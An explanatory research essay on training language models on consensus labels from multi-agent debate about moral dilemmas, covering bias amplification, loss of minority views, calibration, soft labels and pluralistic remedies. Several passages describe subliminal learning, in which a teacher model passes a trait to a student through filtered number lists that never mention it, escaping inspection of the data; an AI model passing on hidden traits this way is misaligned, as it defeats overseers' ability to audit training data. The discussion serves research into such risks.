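The order of speaking mattered even with two agents. When neither could see the other's verdict, GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed immediately on 66 per cent of the disputes. That rose to almost 90 per cent when GPT-4.1 answered after reading Claude's verdict, and fell to about 40 per cent when Claude answered after reading GPT-4.1's. Yet GPT-4.1 almost never changed a verdict it had already given. In debates where both agents answered at the same time, it revised its opening verdict in at most 3.1 per cent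 of disputes, while Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash revised theirs in 28 to 41 per cent.

So the same model could dominate a discussion or follow the others, depending on whether it had to commit to an answer first. The consensus labels would differ too, even without any new moral argument. These models are now old, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so the general finding that procedure affects the outcome is more reliable than the findings about any particular model.

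### From consensus labels to the trained model

The main experiments on consensus training measured accuracy on checkable questions, and none measured a moral bias before and after training. The nearest result on moral questions comes from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, whose model after training still sided with whoever told the story. They rewarded arguments instead of the most common verdict, so their result doesn't show how rewarding that verdict would affect the bias.

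A little mathematics helps to identify where a change could come from. If a model imitates a random sample of its own answers, it doesn't change on average. Write π(y) for the probability that it gives answer y, and ∇ for the direction in which training pushes the weights. The average push is then

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

Training a model on its own ordinary answers has no effect on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the effects of common and rare answers cancel out. A finite sample will still change the model, but not in a consistent direction. Any consistent change from consensus training must therefore come from a difference between the training texts and the model's ordinary answers. The most likely sources of that difference are the discussion that produced the texts and the vote that selected them.

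Keeping only the answers that win the vote can also make features that nobody voted on more common in the training data. Suppose that 60 per cent of the agents' answers to the promise question are "yes", and that 80 per cent of the "yes" answers appeal to family duty, compared with 30 per cent of the "no" answers. Appeals to family duty then occur in 60 per cent of all the answers, but in 80 per cent of the training texts if developers keep only the "yes" answers. Fine-tuning on these texts also trains the model to appeal to family duty, and it may do so when a user asks about inheritance or a job abroad.

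Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured this kind of spread in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), though not with consensus labels. They fine-tuned four models towards one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They then tested each trained model on 66 values, in situations where two values lead to different actions.

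If a model acts on a value in a share a of cases before training and a′ afterwards, the score for an increase is (a′ − a) / (1 − a), the share of the possible increase that training achieved. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent, for instance, scores 0.5. The score for a decrease is (a′ − a) / a, so −1 means that the model no longer acts on the value.

Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured spread, so it was almost useless for predicting which values would move together. Comparing the models' internal activity while they produced text for and against each value predicted the spread better, with a correlation of about 0.45. A developer who read a set of consensus labels would therefore have little idea which other values the training might change. The effects of training on consensus data may spread differently, however, because these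 data don't promote a single value as consistently as Liu and colleagues' training sets did.

A trait can even pass between models through texts that have nothing to do with it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and others instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models. Cloud and others also gave a mathematical argument that a small training step on any of the teacher's output tends to move a student with the same initial weights towards the teacher.

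Debating copies of a model share a base model with the student, as the teacher did in the subliminal learning experiment with owls. But that teacher had a preference for owls that its student lacked, whereas copies without special instructions have the same biases as the student. Hidden transfer is therefore a greater concern when developers give the agents personas or reuse agents from an earlier training cycle. For example, an agent instructed to put family first might pass on that priority through answers that never mention families. No experiment has yet tested this with consensus data.

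### How repeated training loses rare views

If the cycle is repeated, a model trained on its own output may also gradually stop producing content that was already rare. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes this effect in a series of models, each trained on text from the previous one. Rare content disappeared first. One cause is chance. If a model gives a certain view in 10 per cent of its answers, a sample of 20 answers has a 12 per cent probability of omitting it. A model trained on that sample will give the view less often, so the next sample is more likely to omit it too.

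Later researchers objected that developers don't usually throw away their older data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and others found that errors kept growing when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed within limits when the output was added to the earlier data, which still included the original human text and its rare cases.

Consensus training removes minority views much faster than random sampling does. According to the voting formula, a view that starts at 10 per cent almost disappears after two rounds of majority voting. With random sampling, its share can rise or fall, but its expected share stays at 10 per cent.

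Keeping the old data wouldn't solve this if it consisted of the first cycle's consensus labels, because the vote had already removed most minority answers. Developers would have to keep the agents' opening answers or collect answers from people. This is an inference from the voting formula and from experiments on ordinary text, and it concerns rare answers to a single question. A view that is rare across all questions might survive if it is the majority answer to a few of them.

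### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to replace copies of one model with agents from different developers, which adds some variety on everyday disputes. Before any discussion, GPT-4.1 judged the storyteller "not at fault" in 79 to 85 per cent of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's disputes, compared with about 55 per cent for Claude and 51 per cent for Gemini. On HELM's multiple-choice tests, however, models from different developers still shared most of their errors. Mixing developers also can't remove a bias that they all introduce through similar chatbot training, and Cheung and colleagues' results suggest that there is such a bias.

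Some evidence suggests that a student model gains more from a labeller that makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. They found that the student gained more on tasks where its mistakes had been less like the labeller's, even after adjusting for differences in accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a student can learn from a labeller only what it hasn't already learned. A vote among copies of the student is about as similar to it as a labeller can be. Using agents from different developers should also weaken the kind of hidden transfer that Cloud and others found, at least from agents that don't share the student's base model.

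Developers can also instruct an agent to disagree. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told agents to focus on convincing their opponent, the agents changed their verdicts less and reached consensus less often, but the experiment couldn't show whether the verdicts were any better. When the prompt gave agreement and correctness equal importance, agents changed their verdicts more often but didn't reach consensus more often. An assigned dissenter may also argue for a position only because its prompt requires it to. If it shares a base model with the student, its persona might carry over into training.

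A related method, *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), preserves disagreement that already exists among the agents by filtering their answers between rounds of debate. A language model reads all the answers and the result of the last vote, then picks the answers that differ most from one another and from the majority. The agents read only those answers, in their original wording, along with the vote and a measure of how certain each answer was. This keeps them from treating repetitions of one argument as additional reasons to accept it.

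The method, called Diversity-Aware Retention (DAR), had the best average score across six tests for all four models. One test uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on human preferences between responses, so it is the closest of the six to a question of values.

| Accuracy (per cent) | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-3B | Falcon-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tests, majority vote | 49.9 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 68.5 |
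| Average of six tests, ordinary debate | 52.9 | 54.3 | 72.2 | 68.9 |
| Average of six tests, DAR | 55.9 | 64.0 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Preference test, majority vote | 37.2 | 45.4 | 54.3 | 53.2 |
| Preference test, ordinary debate | 34.6 | 46.0 | 42.2 | 53.2 |
| Preference test, DAR | 37.8 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 54.1 |

On the preference test, DAR scored higher than ordinary debate with every model, but a simple vote scored higher than DAR with Falcon. With Qwen-1.5B, a method that passes on the answers the model was most certain of reached 50.8 per cent, compared with 37.8 for DAR. The advantage of keeping differing messages is therefore less certain on this test than on the average of all six tests.

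DAR can't help with a bias that every agent shares, because there is no differing message to keep. Nguyen and colleagues justify it with the formula for how many independent votes a correlated group is equivalent to. Their derivation assumes that each answer is right on average, so it covers only random errors that happen to coincide. If every agent is biased towards inaction, the average answer is wrong, and choosing more varied messages won't necessarily correct it. Nobody trained a model on the results, and a developer who reduced each debate to one label would lose the disagreement that DAR had preserved.

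Human checks are the only remedy here that brings in judgements from outside the models, but their usefulness depends heavily on what people check. If Cheung and colleagues are right about where the biases came from, asking people whether an answer seems good helped to cause the problem. Each answer may be sensible on its own, and the bias appears only when someone compares two versions of a question. Dolan reports that Maier recommends testing systematically for inconsistent responses instead of relying on people's ratings. People are more likely to notice a tendency to answer "no", which they don't share, than omission bias, which they share to a lesser degree.

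Using another model as the checker would save labour but could reintroduce the shared bias. Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models all gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, but when the same questions were multiple choice, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the Qwen model 41 per cent.

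Biases in wording are much easier to check for. Developers can ask every question in two opposite forms and discard the label if the answers contradict each other. This would catch the model that answers "no" both to breaking the promise and to keeping it. Developers could also let agents state a decision in their own words and have another model record it. When Huang did this, two families of recording models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the decisions that both recorded, and the decisions closely matched separate ratings of how acceptable each course of action was. These checks only test whether a label depends on the wording, so a label that passes could still be wrong or depend on assumptions the agents share.

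### Following one bias through training

Developers could track a bias from the agents' first answers to the trained model in a single experiment. Omission bias would be a good choice because they can measure it without knowing the right answer to any dilemma. They would write each dilemma in two versions that differ only in which option requires action. In the first version, the patient will hear the diagnosis today only if the doctor tells her. In the second, the hospital will send her the result today unless the doctor stops it. The bias score is how much more often a model recommends delaying the diagnosis in the first version than in the second. A model with no omission bias should score about zero.

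The experiment would then have four steps:

1. Three copies of a model answer several hundred such pairs alone, then discuss them. Researchers measure the bias in the opening answers, the final answers and the consensus labels.
2. They train separate copies of the model on four sets of labels: the consensus after discussion, a majority vote on the opening answers, one opening answer picked at random, and the consensus of agents from different developers.
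3. They measure the bias again in each trained copy, answering alone, on new dilemmas about other subjects.
4. They also test unrelated values, to see what else has changed.

The copy trained on random opening answers is the control. Its bias should change little, since imitating a fair sample of its own answers has no consistent effect. If the copy trained on opening votes becomes more biased than the control, the vote caused the increase. Comparing that copy with the one trained after discussion would show whether discussion increases or reduces the bias. The mixed group would show whether using agents from different developers reduces bias in the trained model as well as in the vote. Researchers should repeat each run several times, because training was often unstable in the experiments on mathematics.

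Researchers could also test whether a bias passes to the student through text that never mentions it. They would instruct the agents to put family first, have them debate only arithmetic, and remove any text that mentioned families. They would then train two student models on the rest, one with the same base model as the agents and one with a different base model. If only the first student gave more weight to family in later dilemmas, reading the training data would not be enough to find every bias in it.

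## What happens to expressed uncertainty

Even if the agents shared no bias, a consensus label would leave out how many of them disagreed. A model trained on such labels may sound more certain than the agents were as a group. Whether this is a problem depends on the kind of uncertainty, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example on the promise question | What a developer needs to measure it |
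|---|---|---|
| Variation across samples | The model answers "yes" in six attempts out of ten and "no" in four | Repeated sampling |
| Stated confidence | The model answers "yes" and adds that it is 60 per cent sure | The answer itself, or the probability the model gives it |
| Calibration | Of all the answers the model is 60 per cent sure of, 60 per cent are right | Known answers |
| Acknowledged disagreement | The model writes that thoughtful people disagree about whether the sister's need outweighs the promise | Readers, and evidence of what people think |

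A developer can measure the first two on any question, but it isn't obvious what a stated confidence of 60 per cent means on a moral question. On a mathematics problem, it means the chance that the answer is correct. On the promise question, it could mean the chance that there is a moral fact in the sister's favour, the share of people who would agree, or just how often the model would give the same answer again.

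Calibration requires an answer key. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compute by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in band k and N is the total number of answers. If a model gives 90 per cent confidence for each of 100 answers and 70 of them are right, that band has a gap of 0.2. The formula can't be used for unverifiable questions, because nobody can measure the accuracy of the answers. If moral realism is true, a model's moral confidence may still be well or badly calibrated, but nobody can find out which. Developers can instead test how well the model predicts public opinion, by asking it what share of people would tell the man to go to the hospital and comparing its estimate with a survey.

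A survey can also show whether a model acknowledges disagreement. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared language models with nearly 700 people who had labelled the moral values in texts. They modelled disagreement among people separately from the models' own uncertainty, rather than treating the majority label as the truth. The two are easy to confuse, but they differ because a model can be quite sure that people disagree.

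A model can also vary its answers without acknowledging disagreement, or the reverse. Suppose one model answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent, always without qualification. A user who asks it once sees no sign that the answer could have been different. Another model always says that the man should go to the hospital, but adds that someone who takes promises more seriously could reasonably disagree, so every user learns about the disagreement. Consensus training most directly affects how much answers vary, so what users lose depends largely on how the wording of the answers changes.

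### Agreement and accuracy in MACA

Samanta and colleagues report that after training with MACA, the share of GSM8K debates in which three copies of Qwen-2B reached a unanimous final answer rose from 13.4 to 43.4 per cent. Debates in which no two agents agreed fell from 45.6 to 19.8 per cent, while 2 to 1 votes became more common. Some of the increase in agreement came from agents finishing their answers properly, since unreadable responses fell from 13.8 to 0.6 per cent.

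When models answered alone, the largest rise in self-consistency was 27.6 percentage points, from 26.4 to 54.0 per cent, for Qwen-2B on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose almost as much. When the model had room for longer answers, its self-consistency rose from 50.6 to 73.5 per cent, and its accuracy again rose by a similar amount. Most of the added agreement was therefore on right answers. Much of the variation it replaced came from slips and unfinished calculations, which are not worth preserving.

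Samanta and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but their figures allow a rough check if self-consistency is treated as a measure of confidence. They report self-consistency and accuracy for nine combinations of model, dataset and test conditions. Self-consistency was higher than accuracy in all nine, and training widened the gap each time, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. This suggests a slight increase in overconfidence, but the evidence is weak because averages can hide larger errors on individual questions.

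If unanimity on moral dilemmas rose from 13 to 43 per cent, there would be no accuracy figure to compare it with. The model might have stopped misreading the questions or stopped giving reasons for one side.

DPO makes the second possibility more worrying because it trains only on questions where the agents disagreed. In Samanta and colleagues' sample of 742 mathematics problems, 70.5 per cent gave a usable preference signal. In a set of moral questions, the usable ones would include the most contested, and each preference pair would train the model away from the minority's reasons.

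### Confidence after training on a model's own answers

The closest measurements of calibration come from models trained on their own answers without a debate. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions, fine-tuned it on those answers and repeated the cycle five times. They tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions. Before training, the model's confidence averaged 96.3 per cent but its accuracy was only 57.3 per cent, so they rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy. They applied the same rescaling after training to see how far its calibration had drifted.

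After five rounds, accuracy had barely changed, at 56.7 per cent, but confidence was now 4.9 points too high. On the 20 per cent of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent.

Training a model on a fair sample of its own answers has no effect on average, so Sumit and colleagues looked for what made their sample unfair and found two causes. The main one was that training used each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer. The other was a common sampling setting that leaves out the least likely words. In the standard version, the entropy of the model's generated text, a measure of its spread, fell by 60 per cent over four rounds. With each answer used once and no words left out, entropy stayed flat, although they ran this version only once.

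A majority vote would bias the sample in a third way. The closest test that Sumit and colleagues ran kept only the half of the answers that the model was most confident in. This made overconfidence worse, though the result again comes from a single run.

They could undo most of the drift without known answers. After each round, they rescaled the model's confidence so that its average spread across the options matched that of the calibrated starting model. For all but one of the training variants, the resulting calibration error was within 0.010 of the error they got by rescaling with known answers. Developers could use the same adjustment after consensus training on moral questions to restore the model's original average spread. But the adjustment applies equally to every question, so it can't reveal that training turned a 60 per cent lean into near-certainty on the promise question.

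Other results are mixed. Huang and colleagues found that calibration error grew as models repeatedly revised their own answers, but fine-tuning on corrected answers increased the error for one model and reduced it for another. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, used training without labels to cut the calibration error of four small models by 56 to 78 per cent. Training a model on its own output evidently doesn't have to make it overconfident. But the researchers needed known answers to tell which way confidence had moved.

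Majority votes can also eliminate correct minority answers. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems while models trained with TTRL, which uses votes without discussion. Across three models and two problem sets, the models learned to solve 0.7 per cent of the problems and got worse on 21.6 per cent. Most of the gain in average accuracy came from more consistent answers to problems the models could already solve.

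Llama-3B's accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent, even though the model got worse on 53.8 per cent of them. On the problems it ended up getting wrong, the correct answer received about 58 per cent of the votes at first but almost none by the last third of training, and it rarely recovered after that. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8 per cent of the same problems, so the risk depends heavily on how often the model is right to begin with.

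### The range of opinions a model expresses

The ordinary training that turns a language model into an assistant may already narrow the opinions it expresses. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reviews studies in which models' answers to survey questions clustered around a few options after training on human feedback. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that this training also makes models harder to steer towards a perspective described in the prompt, and that this effect grows with training pressure. If consensus training has the same effect, a user who asked for the friend's side of the promise question might get a weaker case than before.

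A narrower range of answers can be closer to public opinion. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared four versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B, from the raw model to the finished assistant. Later training brought the model's answers closer to people's answers in the World Values Survey but further from those in two other surveys. The effect probably depends on whose views the training data resemble.

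On contested medical choices, models vary much less than people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 14 scenarios in which two patients need the same kidney and differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Across all 14, 17.31 per cent of people's choices went against the majority. For eight language models, each sampled 60 times per scenario, the figure was between 0.24 and 6.19 per cent. The models also rarely chose an undecided option, such as flipping a coin, when the researchers offered one.

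This compares many people with one model sampled many times. It shows that repeated samples from one model are a poor substitute for a population, which matters for any method that measures disagreement among copies of a model. It doesn't show that the models are more dogmatic than individuals, because a single person might also give the same answer 60 times.

### Hard and soft labels

Suppose ten agents discuss the promise question and seven of them finally answer "yes". The hard label is a plain "yes". If q is the probability that the model in training answers "yes", its loss is −log q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1. A soft label keeps the 7 to 3 split:

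L = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This loss is lowest when q = 0.7.

| Probability that the model answers "yes" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The hard label therefore drives the model towards 100 per cent, whereas the soft label penalises it for going past 70. Even the best fit to the soft label leaves a loss of about 0.61 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. More training can't remove this. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, explain why by dividing the loss into two parts:

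L = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first part is the entropy of the label p, which measures how evenly the label is split and doesn't depend on the model. It is 0.61 for a 7 to 3 split. The second part measures how far the model is from the label. For the same split, it is zero at q = 0.7 and 0.78 at q = 0.99.

Developers can preserve the split without fractional labels by training the model once on each of the ten final answers, seven "yes" and three "no". The average loss for the verdict is then the same as with the soft label. The split disappears only when a program discards the minority answers or replaces them with the majority's.

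Singh and colleagues tested soft labels on three datasets in which people had disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or what an ambiguous picture shows. They trained small classifiers on either the full split among the annotators or the majority label alone. Training on the full split raised accuracy from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent on the sentence pairs and made little difference on the other two datasets.

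Soft labels also brought the models' answers closer to the annotators' split on all three datasets. The paper gives the average improvement as 32 per cent, but its results work out at 13, 16 and 32 per cent, or about 20 on average. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28, but the model still often wasn't uncertain where the annotators disagreed. The experiment didn't include models that write text.

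When Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two sampled answers to each question instead of one, the model became better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, but it also became underconfident by 6.9 points. Keeping more of the answers in the fine-tuning data may therefore require a separate correction for underconfidence.

### What a split among copies measures

The annotators in Singh and colleagues' data were different people, whereas ten copies of one model differ only in the random choice of words. A 7 to 3 split among the copies may therefore reflect sampling noise rather than justified moral doubt.

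The split can be arbitrary because it depends on the sampling temperature, which the developer chooses. Suppose a model chooses directly between "yes" and "no", and picks "yes" with probability 0.7 at a temperature of 1. It would pick "yes" with probability 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.60 at a temperature of 2. The soft label would change even though the facts about the promise, the friend and the sister stayed the same.

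More samples don't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways in which a majority label can be wrong. The model's usual answer may be wrong, or the model may usually be right but happen to give the wrong answer more often in one sample. For a question with two answers, they show that the probability of a sample majority that differs from the model's usual answer is at most

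exp[−2m(ρ − ½)²],

where m is the number of samples and ρ is the probability of a correct answer. This falls quickly as m grows. If a model gives its usual answer 70 per cent of the time, a vote of 11 samples goes the other way about 8 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 does so less than once in 3,000. But extra samples can't correct a usual answer that is wrong, as with a shared error, and Wang and colleagues conclude that developers generally can't identify this problem without outside information.

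For a moral question, a very large vote would therefore precisely estimate what this model tends to say, but it wouldn't show whether the tendency is justified or whether people share it. The kidney experiment suggests that a soft label from copies would often record too little disagreement. If only 0.24 per cent of a model's answers differ from its majority answer, the soft label is almost identical to a hard one.

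The source of soft labels also matters outside ethics. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared human and model-generated soft labels for images. Training on the human labels brought models closer to human uncertainty. Models easily fitted the generated labels, but then struggled to match human uncertainty.

A split among copies is still a useful warning. If seven agents answer "yes" and three "no", a developer knows that another debate could have produced the opposite label, and that someone should look at the reasons. The developer can't tell from the vote count whether the minority traces contain an obvious misreading or an objection that many people would make.

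### Keeping disagreement in the training data

The simplest way to avoid training a model to be certain about split questions is to leave them out of the training data. Developers would choose a threshold, such as nine votes out of ten, and discard any question with less agreement. A threshold of unanimity would leave no pairs for preference training. The model would also see no examples of how to handle contested questions, so it may answer them in the same unhedged style it learned from the easy ones.

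Developers can also keep split questions but reduce their effect on the model. Wang and colleagues do this with a version of DPO that measures how strongly the samples agree on each question. When agreement is weak, training gives more weight to preference pairs that the model already ranks in the same order, so the model changes less. This matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. All the benchmarks had answer keys. The method does not protect against errors that a model makes consistently.

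Lin and colleagues go further and reward some minority answers. Their method measures how often the winner of the vote changes between training steps. While the winner keeps changing, any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes gets a small reward. This raised Llama-3B's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 per cent with ordinary TTRL to 27.6 per cent. A second rule, which often skips questions that were once contested but now have a dominant answer, raised the average from 24.1 to 26.8 per cent.

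On moral questions, the minority reward would help mainly when the vote was nearly tied. Lin and colleagues take 64 samples per question, so with a steady 70–30 split the minority answer would almost never win. It would then get no reward, because the winner wouldn't change. The reward also stops once one answer has dominated for long enough, because it is meant to find the right answer rather than preserve both.

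A third option is to train on whole transcripts. MACA puts the other agents' earlier answers in the prompt, where the model reads them but doesn't learn to write them. To teach the model to raise objections itself, developers would have to include the discussion in the text it learns to produce. Pang and colleagues' experiment with simulated consequences suggests this might help, since including the simulations in the training data preserved an ability that training on conclusions alone had damaged. But a model that writes out three agents' answers and revisions before every reply uses much of the compute that distillation was meant to save.

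A shorter version would put a majority report and a minority report in one answer, rather like a court that publishes a dissenting opinion with its judgment. Developers could produce the training data in five steps:

1. The agents discuss the question and give their final answers.
2. A program groups their reasoning by verdict, without marking either group as wrong.
3. A model writes a short case for each verdict and names the point on which they differ.
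4. People, or agents from each side, check that the report gives their reasons fairly.
5. The developers fine-tune a single model on the question and the combined report.

On the promise question, the report might recommend going to the hospital because the sister's need is urgent. It might then explain that the minority gave more weight to the friend, who had made no other plans, and add that both sides would change their advice if someone else could go with the sister. Preference training could then reward reports that represent both sides well.

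The closest training result is *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, in which one small model learned to give several perspectives without a second model to combine them. Developers should compare any such method with a simple prompt, because in *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, prompting a model covered the range of views better than combining several models. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), some researchers think that ordinary assistants already present a few perspectives when their answers are long enough. If so, consensus training could reduce the number of perspectives simply by making answers shorter, and MACA did shorten answers in mathematics.

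### Choosing whose disagreement to represent

A majority and minority report is a form of Overton pluralism, and a soft label is a form of distributional pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and others, defines both formally and allows an Overton answer to be a set of responses or a single response that combines them. A debate among copies of a model isn't enough for either kind, because the copies may miss a reasonable answer and their votes match only the distribution of the model's own samples.

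Developers could instead give each agent the outlook of a community and weight its vote by the community's size. Feng and others used a similar method in 2024, with separate models for different communities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this requires each model to represent its community well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. It instead uses data on people's actual values for every question.

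A small amount of human data can be effective. When Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned models on a few human decisions about kidneys, the models made choices closer to people's and expressed indecision more often, but they still didn't match the pattern of human uncertainty. A developer could use human votes to measure how opinion splits and the agents' discussion to supply the reasons. This would cost more than a debate among copies, but people would need to vote only on the questions where their disagreement matters.

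Matching a model's answers to a population's views is also a moral choice. If 90 per cent of people in a country approved of a cruel practice, a distributional model for that country would approve of it in 90 per cent of its answers. Distributional and Overton pluralism both still require moral judgement, but they make the developers' choice easier to see than a consensus label does.

### The case for decisive answers

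The man with two obligations still has to choose between them, and a balanced list of considerations may not help him, especially if he had already thought of them all. A model that always declines to choose leaves the decision entirely to him.

Reporting every minority answer can also mislead. In Samanta and colleagues' sample of mathematics problems, most of the dissent came from mistakes. Some minority answers to moral questions will rest on a misreading or an obvious logical error. A model that presented these as respectable positions would suggest more disagreement than there is, as would a model that gave a case for slavery beside the case against it.

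Variation across samples also has the disadvantage of treating identical cases differently. If a model recommends the hospital 70 per cent of the time, 30 of every 100 men in the same position will get the opposite advice by chance. A steady answer avoids this, and critics can examine it more easily because they know what the model will say.

Dickerson and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that a model which always returns one option can make that option look authoritative and reasonable disagreement harder to see. The danger grows with the number of users, because one model could steer all hundred men toward the same choice, whereas a hundred friends would give them different advice.

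These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because those for decisiveness are mostly about the recommendation and those against it are mostly about the explanation. A vote could reasonably decide which recommendation comes first, as long as the training text also kept any serious objection. The model could tell each of the hundred men to go to the hospital, explain that he has a real obligation to his friend, and say that its advice would change if the appointment were routine.
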